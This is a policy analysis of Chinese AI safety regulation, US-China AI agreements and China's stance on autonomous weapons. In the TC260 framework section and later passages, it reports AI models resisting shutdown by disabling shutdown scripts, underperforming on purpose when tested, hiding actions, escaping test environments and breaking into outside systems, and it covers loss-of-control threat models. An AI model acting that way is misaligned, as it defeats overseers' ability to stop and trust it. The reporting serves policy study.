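The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration. This covers almost any public chatbot. The company does the assessment itself and sends the results to the Administration's provincial office, which makes its own checks before the national office decides. The Administration had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

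To pass the assessment, a model must meet requirements that TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published in 2024. Testers ask it at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden ones. It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions on a harmless list, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

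A red line needs a test, a failing score and an official who can refuse approval before it constrains anyone. China already has all three for the risks on TC260's 2024 list, which all concern what a model's data or answers contain. In the same document, TC260 told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in making biological or chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these risks.

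The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Developers that do offer it to the public must train on lawful data, and TC260 told them to reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. If a public chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model (by further training, for example) and report to the authorities. The heaviest penalty in the measures themselves is an order to suspend the service.

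### Labels and artificial companions

Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a mark people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute this material must check for the labels. The rules do not limit how capable AI systems can be.

Rules on human-like services followed on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration's December 2025 draft covered public products that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. It would have required companies to remind users that they were talking to a machine, interrupt them after two hours of continuous use and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. Services with a million registered users would have needed a security assessment. The South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents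 as new rules loom* (2026) that the two companies were withdrawing features to comply. So Beijing will make its companies give up a popular product when it thinks the product harms people.

| Rules | Training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, 2023 | Lawful data, for models meant for the public | Exempt | Assessment and filing |
| Labelling, 2025 | None | None | Visible and hidden labels |
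| Human-like services, 2026 (from the draft) | Data management | None | Warnings, time reminders, assessment of large services |

### Could the state halt a training run?

None of these rules expressly gives officials the power to stop a company from training a model. Zhou Hui seems to see the same gap, since he has proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development of dangerous systems. According to Concordia AI, he lists this power among the measures that should come after a comprehensive AI law.

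The gap probably matters less in China than it would in the United States. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to begin, and few people doubt that the party could stop a training run. But an informal power is of little use in a reciprocal limit, because the other side can't tell when or why officials would use it.

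Officials have begun to plan for AI emergencies. According to Concordia AI, the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. That September, TC260 published guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents, though Concordia AI notes that they don't explicitly address frontier risks.

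Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that measures from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. He adds that American law doesn't generally require public disclosure either. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their agents' attacks, while many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests.

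China's regulation of AI agents comes closest to addressing the behaviour that worries safety researchers. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. China is preparing a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said would be the world's first. The standard could turn some of this guidance into tests that products must pass. It would still fall far short of Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside the laboratories, which Beijing has not adopted for its own companies.

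### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which Guo cited to Bloomberg, is guidance from TC260. The Carnegie Endowment describes the second version as non-binding but a possible preview of technical standards and regulations. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, and the passages on loss of control have become more concrete each time.

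SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), a copy of TC260's official English text, presents the framework as a way of carrying out Xi's 2023 initiative. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, TC260 could not rule out that AI might one day obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. The framework advised users in critical sectors not to rely wholly on AI for decisions, and to be able to switch to people or older systems after an accident.

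The September 2025 version added a possible cause, in which AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and then start gathering resources and copying itself. TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). A later commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, and referred to AI "breaking loose".

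TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which came out on 14 September 2026, now treats some dangers as current rather than future. One box cites industry reports of models that refused to stop when users ordered them to shut down. Some altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. The box also describes models that broke out of isolation and entered real external systems to raise their scores, which fits the July attack on Hugging Face. TC260 concluded that such behaviour poses new challenges to "interruptibility" (可中断性), the ability to stop a running system.

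In the Chinese text of the preface to version 3.0, TC260 wrote that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself through recursive self-improvement, and that whether its speed and direction will exceed people's foresight and control "needs attention and vigilance" (需要予以关注和警惕). Amodei had made much the same observation two days earlier as his reason for slowing down. TC260, by contrast, gives development and *anquan* equal weight in its principles, and then calls the innovative development of AI the "first priority" (第一要务). It asks for an inclusive attitude towards research, with room for error in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try new products under supervision.

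Two other principles leave more room for restraint. The first calls for the authorities to act promptly against risks to "human survival and development", but doesn't specify how. The introduction to the principles calls for active study of common norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, but doesn't establish any. TC260 also repeated Xi's July formula on human control.

Version 3.0 also helps to explain what Xi meant in Shanghai by "inherent and secondary risks". TC260 classes refusal to shut down as an inherent risk, a flaw in the model itself. It classes escape from human control as a secondary risk, alongside harm to society and the environment. But the inherent risks also include "unilateral coercive measures" such as export controls, by which "individual countries" cut off chips and software. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree to reduce the inherent risks of AI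 and mean different things. A commentary in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, calls the clause on coercive measures the most notable in the document, and adds that the appendix on trustworthy AI includes a right not to be forced to take sides.

According to the same commentary, the new version grades risk on five levels, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Its long appendix on agents says each should have its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, and that a person should approve high-risk operations. The grading goes further than the 2025 action plan, which only promised to explore tiers, but it still just sorts systems, and TC260 has no power to forbid one.

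Sources disagree about how seriously regulators take loss of control. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found them still focused mainly on information security and politically sensitive content, and judged proposals about loss of control unlikely to gain traction. On 1 September, six weeks after WAIC, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, urged particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework under the Administration's guidance. The Asia Society's account therefore looks out of date on what regulators worry about, though it still describes the rules they enforce.

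### What companies have promised

Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, signed the AI safety commitments of December 2024. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect their data and infrastructure, let outsiders oversee more of their work and support research on frontier safety. The state-linked institute CAICT, which works closely with the industry alliance behind the pledge, asked companies for details of their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025 and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as examples. Concordia AI called the pledge the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had taken, but noted that nothing enforces it.

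The December pledge also leaves a company free to decide what to do if it finds that its new model is dangerous, so it is not a conditional halt. Three Chinese companies had signed the commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, which put more weight on defining thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, while the December pledge has more about process.

CAICT and others presented the revised pledge at a conference session in Shanghai in July 2025 and planned to put it into practice through disclosure and testing, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site. The official English title translates the single word *anquan* as "security and safety".

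The China AI Safety and Development Association hosted the session. It launched at the Paris summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Its founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and CAICT. Its Chinese name describes a research network for AI "development and *anquan*", reversing the order in the English name.

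No government representative had publicly endorsed the association when it launched, and Concordia AI doubted whether it had a domestic mandate or the means to test models. It has no evident authority over the companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new world AI organisation would replace the association as China's main channel for AI safety work abroad. That would hurt the prospects for technical talks, because the association's members include laboratories that test frontier models, while the new organisation's first task is capacity-building.

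### What tests of Chinese models found

CAICT's November 2025 tests of coding models are the most detailed official evidence on misuse. Only four of the 15 models rated better than medium risk. When people without expertise asked for attack code, 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when faced with advanced attacks on their safeguards. Concordia AI reports that they resisted in 53.7% of cases when testers asked them to rewrite existing code for malicious ends.

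Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, whose models CAICT tested, had all signed the commitments eleven months earlier. CAICT also observed that foreign tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests focus on compliance with China's laws, policies and values. A model could therefore meet the regulator's requirements and still write malware on request. CAICT did not tie release to its ratings, so the models it rated high-risk faced no automatic consequence.

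Concordia AI's monitoring platform scores Chinese and foreign models on a risk index that weighs dangerous abilities against safeguards. Over the year to late 2025, the highest score rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. Cyberattack scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell, so their developers seem to have improved safeguards as the models became more capable.

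The improvement didn't extend to loss of control. The indices rose severalfold in August 2026, after Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. The rise may reflect the new version as well as changes in the models, so the two years' figures are not directly comparable.

The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI is the only Chinese scheme described here that includes a halt. If a model crosses a red line, it enters a red zone, and developers should suspend its development, its deployment or both. When the laboratory tested recent models in 2025, none had crossed a red line, though most had passed the earlier warning line for persuading and manipulating people. It is not yet known whether a Chinese company would suspend work on a model in the red zone.

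Foreign testers have since seen a Chinese model do what TC260's box describes. Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the UK AI Security Institute's test environment in August 2026, according to The Straits Times. Colville read the Chinese laboratories' technical papers and found accounts of agents using network access that their test environments already allowed, and of some crashing internal systems. None of the papers disclosed a breakout from a properly secured environment. The laboratories have no duty to publish such incidents, so there may have been none, or they may have gone unreported.

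Chinese companies have also made their own decisions about release. Z.ai announced in August that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and presented GLM-5.3 as a help to defenders, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's downloadable files because of the cyber risk. This delay of a flagship product is the kind that the London dialogue statement proposed for open-weight models, although no Chinese rule appears to have required it. Z.ai later removed the list of flaws from its website and said that future findings would go through state databases, Colville adds. In October China introduced new export controls on AI, but Concordia AI judged them "not the end of open weight".

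### Adoption targets and the missing law

The government has set many numerical targets for AI, most of them minimums. In August 2025 the State Council told officials to bring AI into most of the economy and society under the "AI+" programme. It wanted new smart devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A January 2026 CAICT report described innovation and use as driving each other, and argued that growth would last only with a "safety core" built in.

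The government also aims to increase computing power. In October 2023 six ministries set a target of more than 300 exaflops (300 quintillion calculations a second) of national capacity by 2025. Officials therefore already count computing power, as a cap on training would require, but they do so in order to expand it. Some of the Asia Society's interviewees argued that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe by leaving laboratories with less computing power for testing. This may be partly true, but tests normally need far less computing power than training, and the same account says that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance.

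The push to adopt AI directly affects the risk of losing control of it, because the State Council wants agents used everywhere and TC260 now worries about agents most. Officials in a ministry with an adoption target have a reason to interpret the safety guidance loosely. The planned mandatory standard will show whether adoption or safety takes priority, since a strict standard would keep some agents off the market.

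A national AI law could settle such conflicts, but China doesn't have one. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023. By the legislature's 2025 session, its Standing Committee was promising only to "strengthen legislative research", which Concordia AI read as a sign that the law was distant. Officials instead added AI clauses to existing laws and issued narrower rules. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Chinese experts think these measures already amount to a fairly complete system, and ask why the United States, which has no basic federal AI law, should lead the conversation on safety.

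Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reports. By mid-October, Concordia AI was covering new draft laws written by experts. Sun was describing research, which comes before a bill, and he was speaking to a foreign audience a month before the summit with Trump.

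## What China has agreed with the United States on AI

An agreement with Washington is stronger evidence than a speech, because the United States can complain if China breaks it. Between May 2024 and November 2026, the two governments agreed to talk about AI, to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. None of these agreements obliges either country to slow AI development.

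### Geneva, May 2024

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A state television programme said in October 2026 that the officials had discussed the technology's risks and how to govern it globally. In their own accounts of the meeting, Washington said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

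The officials promised only further contact, and even that lapsed. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University's security centre, claims in an essay that Geneva made AI a "standing item" in government talks (in Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a 2026 Tsinghua report). But in autumn 2025 Concordia AI still gave May 2024 as the date of the last meeting.

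### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024, during the annual summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies. Both governments recorded the same understanding in nearly the same words. In the Chinese version, as reported by state television, the leaders affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定) and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Human control over the use of nuclear weapons is the only red line on AI that both governments have put in writing.

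The understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system may still watch for incoming missiles, sort the data and recommend a response, provided that a person gives the order. If the system reported an attack that wasn't happening, a president with ten minutes to decide might well believe it, and neither country would have broken the understanding. Sun describes the consensus more broadly, as keeping nuclear weapons "always under human control", but he thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic.

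The understanding required very little of either side. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and China isn't known to have planned to let a machine launch its missiles. Each country's military carries out the promise on its own, and neither can inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

Still, Beijing accepted the same rule as Washington on a subject it normally refuses to discuss. Four months earlier, it had suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Beijing evidently found it easier to make a promise that nobody could verify than one that required it to reveal something about its arsenal.

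### From Busan to Beijing

AI almost disappeared from the official record after Trump returned to office. When he met Xi in South Korea in autumn 2025, Xi said that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields. Concordia AI reports that the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI. Sun, however, writes that both sides stated after the meeting that they would continue to advance cooperation on AI, and takes this as a sign that Washington wants to stay engaged whichever party is in power. The American silence makes that hard to accept for 2025, though events the next year supported his view.

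Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The published accounts emphasized trade. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), introduces the results as good for business and consumer confidence. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's readout explicitly mentioned the countries' rivalry over technology.

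Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later disclosed the agreement on AI, and Guo Jiakun confirmed it on 19 May in reply to a question, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Guo said that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI and that the two countries should work together to promote the "development and governance" of the technology. He did not mention risk, give a date or name the officials who would take part.

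Specialists disagreed about how valuable this was. Fudan University thought that AI cooperation had promising long-term prospects and that the meeting had made discussion of the subject more pragmatic. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. The uncertainty was reasonable, since the two governments had agreed to a dialogue once before and let it lapse.

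### The Washington summit, September 2026

This time officials followed up, and the two countries' economic negotiators also discussed AI when they met the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

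Xi and Trump met on 24 September. Late the next day, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the fact sheet, the two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed on a communication channel for incidents. Chinese state television lists the same three results in Chinese. Both versions refer to a "next" exchange, so the negotiators may have counted their weekend talks as the first.

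The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House named it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Chinese accounts call it the China–US AI dialogue (中美人工智能对话). On 28 September, four days after the agreement the White House described, the foreign ministry's Guo called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

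Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because to him it means fake, and on 29 September he ordered the US government to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The name "super intelligence" could cause trouble in a later agreement. Washington now uses it for every AI system, including ordinary chatbots, while Zeng Yi and the scientists who signed the 2025 statement use "superintelligence" to mean a future system that far exceeds people. A promise to restrict "super intelligence" could therefore be read as covering every AI system on the market or none that exists yet.

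The governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. Beijing would like it to lead towards international rules, on its own terms, and the White House has already ruled that out. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and in the same answer asked for the UN to have a central role in a fairer system of global governance. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control".

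### What would count as an incident

Neither government has defined which incidents the channel covers. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it's also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

Within China, TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025 sort AI incidents into four levels of severity and require companies to notify regulators of significant ones. Concordia AI gives large-scale misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of the level below. The guidelines leave out loss of control, so American officials who want to hear about an AI agent escaping its operators might instead be warned about misinformation. Gong Ke's proposal in Hong Kong that the two countries agree on what counts as an accident was meant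 to address this gap.

Even with a good definition, a government can pass on only what it knows. State television's programme describes an OpenAI agent that broke into the data portal of an Australian health institute in June 2026, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed in August and emailed the Australians on 10 September, nearly three months after the break-in. If the portal had been Chinese, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would have been no faster, because for most of that time nobody in Washington knew. The hotline depends on companies that monitor their agents and have a duty to report quickly.

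OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, compared the idea to the "red telephone" between Moscow and Washington, though state television points out that the 1963 hotline carried written messages. A better reason for doubt is that a channel doesn't oblige anyone to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

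Kevin Rudd, president of the Asia Society, told state television that he understood the channel was already running. In November, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it.

### Bessent's account and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", share practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, and alert each other directly to serious incidents. He reportedly made no promise to slow development, and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

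Most of this was expectation. *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language report from Hong Kong's Phoenix Television, says Bessent hoped (期望) to build the channel and exchange testing norms. It says China's ambassador, Xie Feng, offered wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture at the same dinner, but does not mention him confirming Bessent's list.

An exchange of testing methods could still be valuable because Chinese tests focus on content and American ones on dangerous abilities. If testers from the two countries compared how they check whether a model can copy itself or write working attack code, they would have the start of a common measure. But they could also compare methods for years without agreeing on what score counts as failing.

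Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese readout included promises of greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The United States had not published its own account by 20 November, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

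Trump gave the American account in interviews, telling NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have some limits on the technology, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to Zhang Hanyu of the Hong Kong news site HK01. This is the closest the two leaders have come to agreeing on limits to AI itself, and it rests on Trump's recollection of a conversation that did not cover what the limits would be. In Shenzhen, Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", a position that Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted with Xi's.

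Bessent reported a more definite result in a CNBC interview on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives two versions of it. In one, people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation should start without a person's involvement. Only the first version would cover a drone choosing a single target. "Involved" could also describe an officer who approved a plan hours before the machine carried it out.

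The Chinese sources quoted here don't confirm either version. Xi's phrase about human control is vaguer and does not mention armed forces. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) found on 28 November that neither government had explained how it would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than the Lima understanding, which both governments wrote down.

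Whether the dialogue itself met in November is unclear. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, and the leaders talked about AI there, which might be enough to satisfy the deadline. But Bloomberg's report mentions no separate session of officials. China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade, another product of the year's summits, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A session on AI would probably have been announced too, though officials may have met in private. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

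Meanwhile, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Keeping the understanding separate from competition makes it easier to agree on warnings. That separation would be harder to maintain with a limit on frontier models, which would directly affect which country was ahead.

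### What the Tsinghua researchers propose

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of Track 2 talks on AI since October 2019. The June 2026 report draws on those talks, but the Tsinghua researchers wrote it without Brookings. Its proposals come from Chinese scholars who know the American arguments well, and Brookings's participation in the talks does not mean it endorses the proposals.

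Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, worries that one country will mistake a technical failure in the other's AI for a deliberate attack. A system that attacks a foreign power grid because of a fault looks much the same to the country attacked as one acting on orders. She proposes more expert talks on frontier risks, better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of testing, and confidence-building measures in military AI and cyber operations. Within five months, incident alerts and an exchange on testing were on the official agenda. The Tsinghua report may have helped, but the American negotiators proposed the alert system, and the attack on Hugging Face in July had given both governments their own reason to discuss such measures.

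Sun wants to extend the nuclear understanding. China and the United States could persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and then take it to the UN. Russia would matter most, given what Britain and France had already said. China and the United States could also apply the principle to other strategic weapons, with scholars working out which ones. Sun's most useful idea is to break a nuclear system and a possible conflict into steps and identify the risk AI poses at each one. This would address the weakness in the Lima wording, because the two sides could then agree, for example, that AI may sort satellite images but not judge whether an attack is under way.

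He is cautious about how fast this can happen, because nuclear forces are too secret for much openness soon and verification is difficult. He would therefore start with civilian subjects, including loss of control, biosecurity and a way of sorting AI risks into tiers that many countries could accept. Neither Sun nor Xiao asks for a cap on models, a pause or inspections, but their proposals would make a limit easier to negotiate later.

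### Which parts of a limit exist

| Agreement | What was promised | Who has to act | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks | Diplomats | Whether they meet |
| Lima, November 2024 | People decide on nuclear use | Both militaries | Nothing, without access to command systems |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue | Unnamed officials | Whether they meet |
| Washington, September 2026 | An exchange by November and an incident channel | Both governments, relying on companies for information | Dates of meetings, and alerts if either side publishes them |
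| Shenzhen, November 2026, on Bessent's account | No major military operation without a person | Both militaries | Nothing yet |

The two governments have agreed on one part of what a reciprocal limit would need, a channel for warnings. Shared definitions are incomplete, because the Brookings and Tsinghua scholars have published glossaries but the governments can't agree on a name for the technology. Bessent's exchange of testing methods might eventually provide a common measure.

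The two governments have not set a level of computing power or a capability at which either country would have to act, so neither could accuse the other of crossing a threshold. They also have not agreed on consequences for a breach, or on a clause that would let one side resume development if the other cheats.

Inspection may be the hardest part to add to an agreement. Because Washington opposes international control, the two countries would have to inspect each other's data centres, which neither government has proposed.

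In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could agree on the treaty quickly because each could detect the other's explosions from far away. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect without inspectors on the ground. Satellite images can likewise reveal a large data centre and be used to estimate its power use, but they can't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

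## China's position on autonomous weapons as a test case

The understanding that Biden and Xi reached in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China has a much longer record on AI weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Its diplomats have spoken publicly about them since 2013 and have proposed banning some of them. This record gives some idea of how Beijing might bargain over frontier AI, because China has had a decade to work out the details of a limit and put them in writing.

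### The talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms likely to cause excessive injury or to strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its rules are in separate protocols on subjects such as landmines and blinding lasers, and members can add new ones. The 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The treaty has no inspectors.

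Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts two years later. In its *Working paper* (2025), China noted that it belongs to the convention and all five of its protocols, and called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for the subject.

These talks resemble a negotiation over frontier AI because in both cases the technology could decide who wins a war, the United States and China are both developing it, and countries disagree about what the central term means. China went further here than it has on frontier AI, because it asked for a new binding rule.

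### A ban on use

China first backed a binding rule on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in December 2016, in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016). Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the main sentence, which supports "a legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS". China's model was the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans countries from using or transferring such lasers but not from developing or making them.

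On 13 April 2018, the last day of a meeting of the expert group, the Chinese delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. A campaigners' statement published by Human Rights Watch (2018) the same day welcomed this as a first. Campaigners had asked the delegation how far the ban would go, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) records that China wanted to ban use, "but not development or production". The campaign added China to its list of 26 countries in favour of a ban, with an asterisk.

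At that meeting China was still more favourable to new law than the other big military powers. France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States all rejected any move to negotiate.

China's written position was less supportive of a ban than its announcement. In a paper submitted a few days earlier, China didn't repeat the 2016 call for a protocol, and argued against any "prejudged outcome which may impede the development of AI technology". On the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania took the coincidence as a sign that the diplomacy was unlikely to stop Beijing from building such weapons. The contest didn't contradict the announcement, because a ban on use would still have let an army develop, build and stockpile swarms.

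### Five features, all required

China's April 2018 paper also listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which the UN issued only in English, kept the list but used it to divide weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. Countries would prohibit the unacceptable weapons and regulate the rest.

China defines an unacceptable autonomous weapon by five characteristics. Such a weapon has enough explosive or other means to kill, carries out its whole task without human intervention or control, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of circumstances and targets, and learns from its surroundings, expanding its abilities beyond what people expected. China suggested a legal instrument against weapons with "all of the five characteristics", again citing blinding lasers. It also described the list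 as "not limited to" these five. If a weapon must have every feature on the list to be banned, each addition would narrow the ban.

Seven European countries proposed a wider ban the same year. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, their proposal would have outlawed lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, whether or not the systems could learn or distinguish military from civilian targets.

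The rules for acceptable weapons are looser. These weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control, people can suspend them "at any time", and their use complies with the law of war. Each country would decide which measures to take and how to carry them out, based on its "national situation". China came closest to proposing a limit on building these weapons when it asked countries for more "self-restraint" in research and development, but a country can't enforce restraint that another country defines for itself.

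### A drone with a recall button

A drone could circle a battlefield, find armoured vehicles with its own cameras and software, and attack them without human approval. An operator could call it back at any moment before it struck. The machine would still make the decision to kill, which is what most people worry about when they hear "autonomous weapon".

| Feature in China's definition | Does the drone have it? |
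|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes, it carries a warhead |
| No human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguable, since an operator is watching and could intervene |
| No way to stop it after launch | No, the operator can recall it |
| Kills regardless of conditions and targets | No, it attacks only armoured vehicles |
| Learns and expands its abilities beyond expectations | No, its software is the same after launch as before |

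The drone's recall button is enough to put it outside the proposed ban. It probably also counts as acceptable if its software recognises armoured vehicles well enough.

Without the button, the drone has three of the five features. It remains outside the ban because it still attacks only armoured vehicles and doesn't learn, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China's paper doesn't explain how to treat a weapon that belongs to neither category. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher writing in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), reads the paper as permitting any weapon that lacks at least one of the five features, given "appropriate" human involvement. The text is a little less clear than that, but it proposes to ban only weapons with all five.

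The button may also fail, because it depends on a radio link and armies routinely jam each other's radio links. China wrote that the purpose of autonomy is to reduce a weapon's dependence on people and outside resources. An operator could therefore lose the ability to recall a drone in the same conditions that make autonomy useful. The definition also doesn't address how many drones one person may supervise. Someone supervising 200 drones could suspend them all, but couldn't check each target before each strike.

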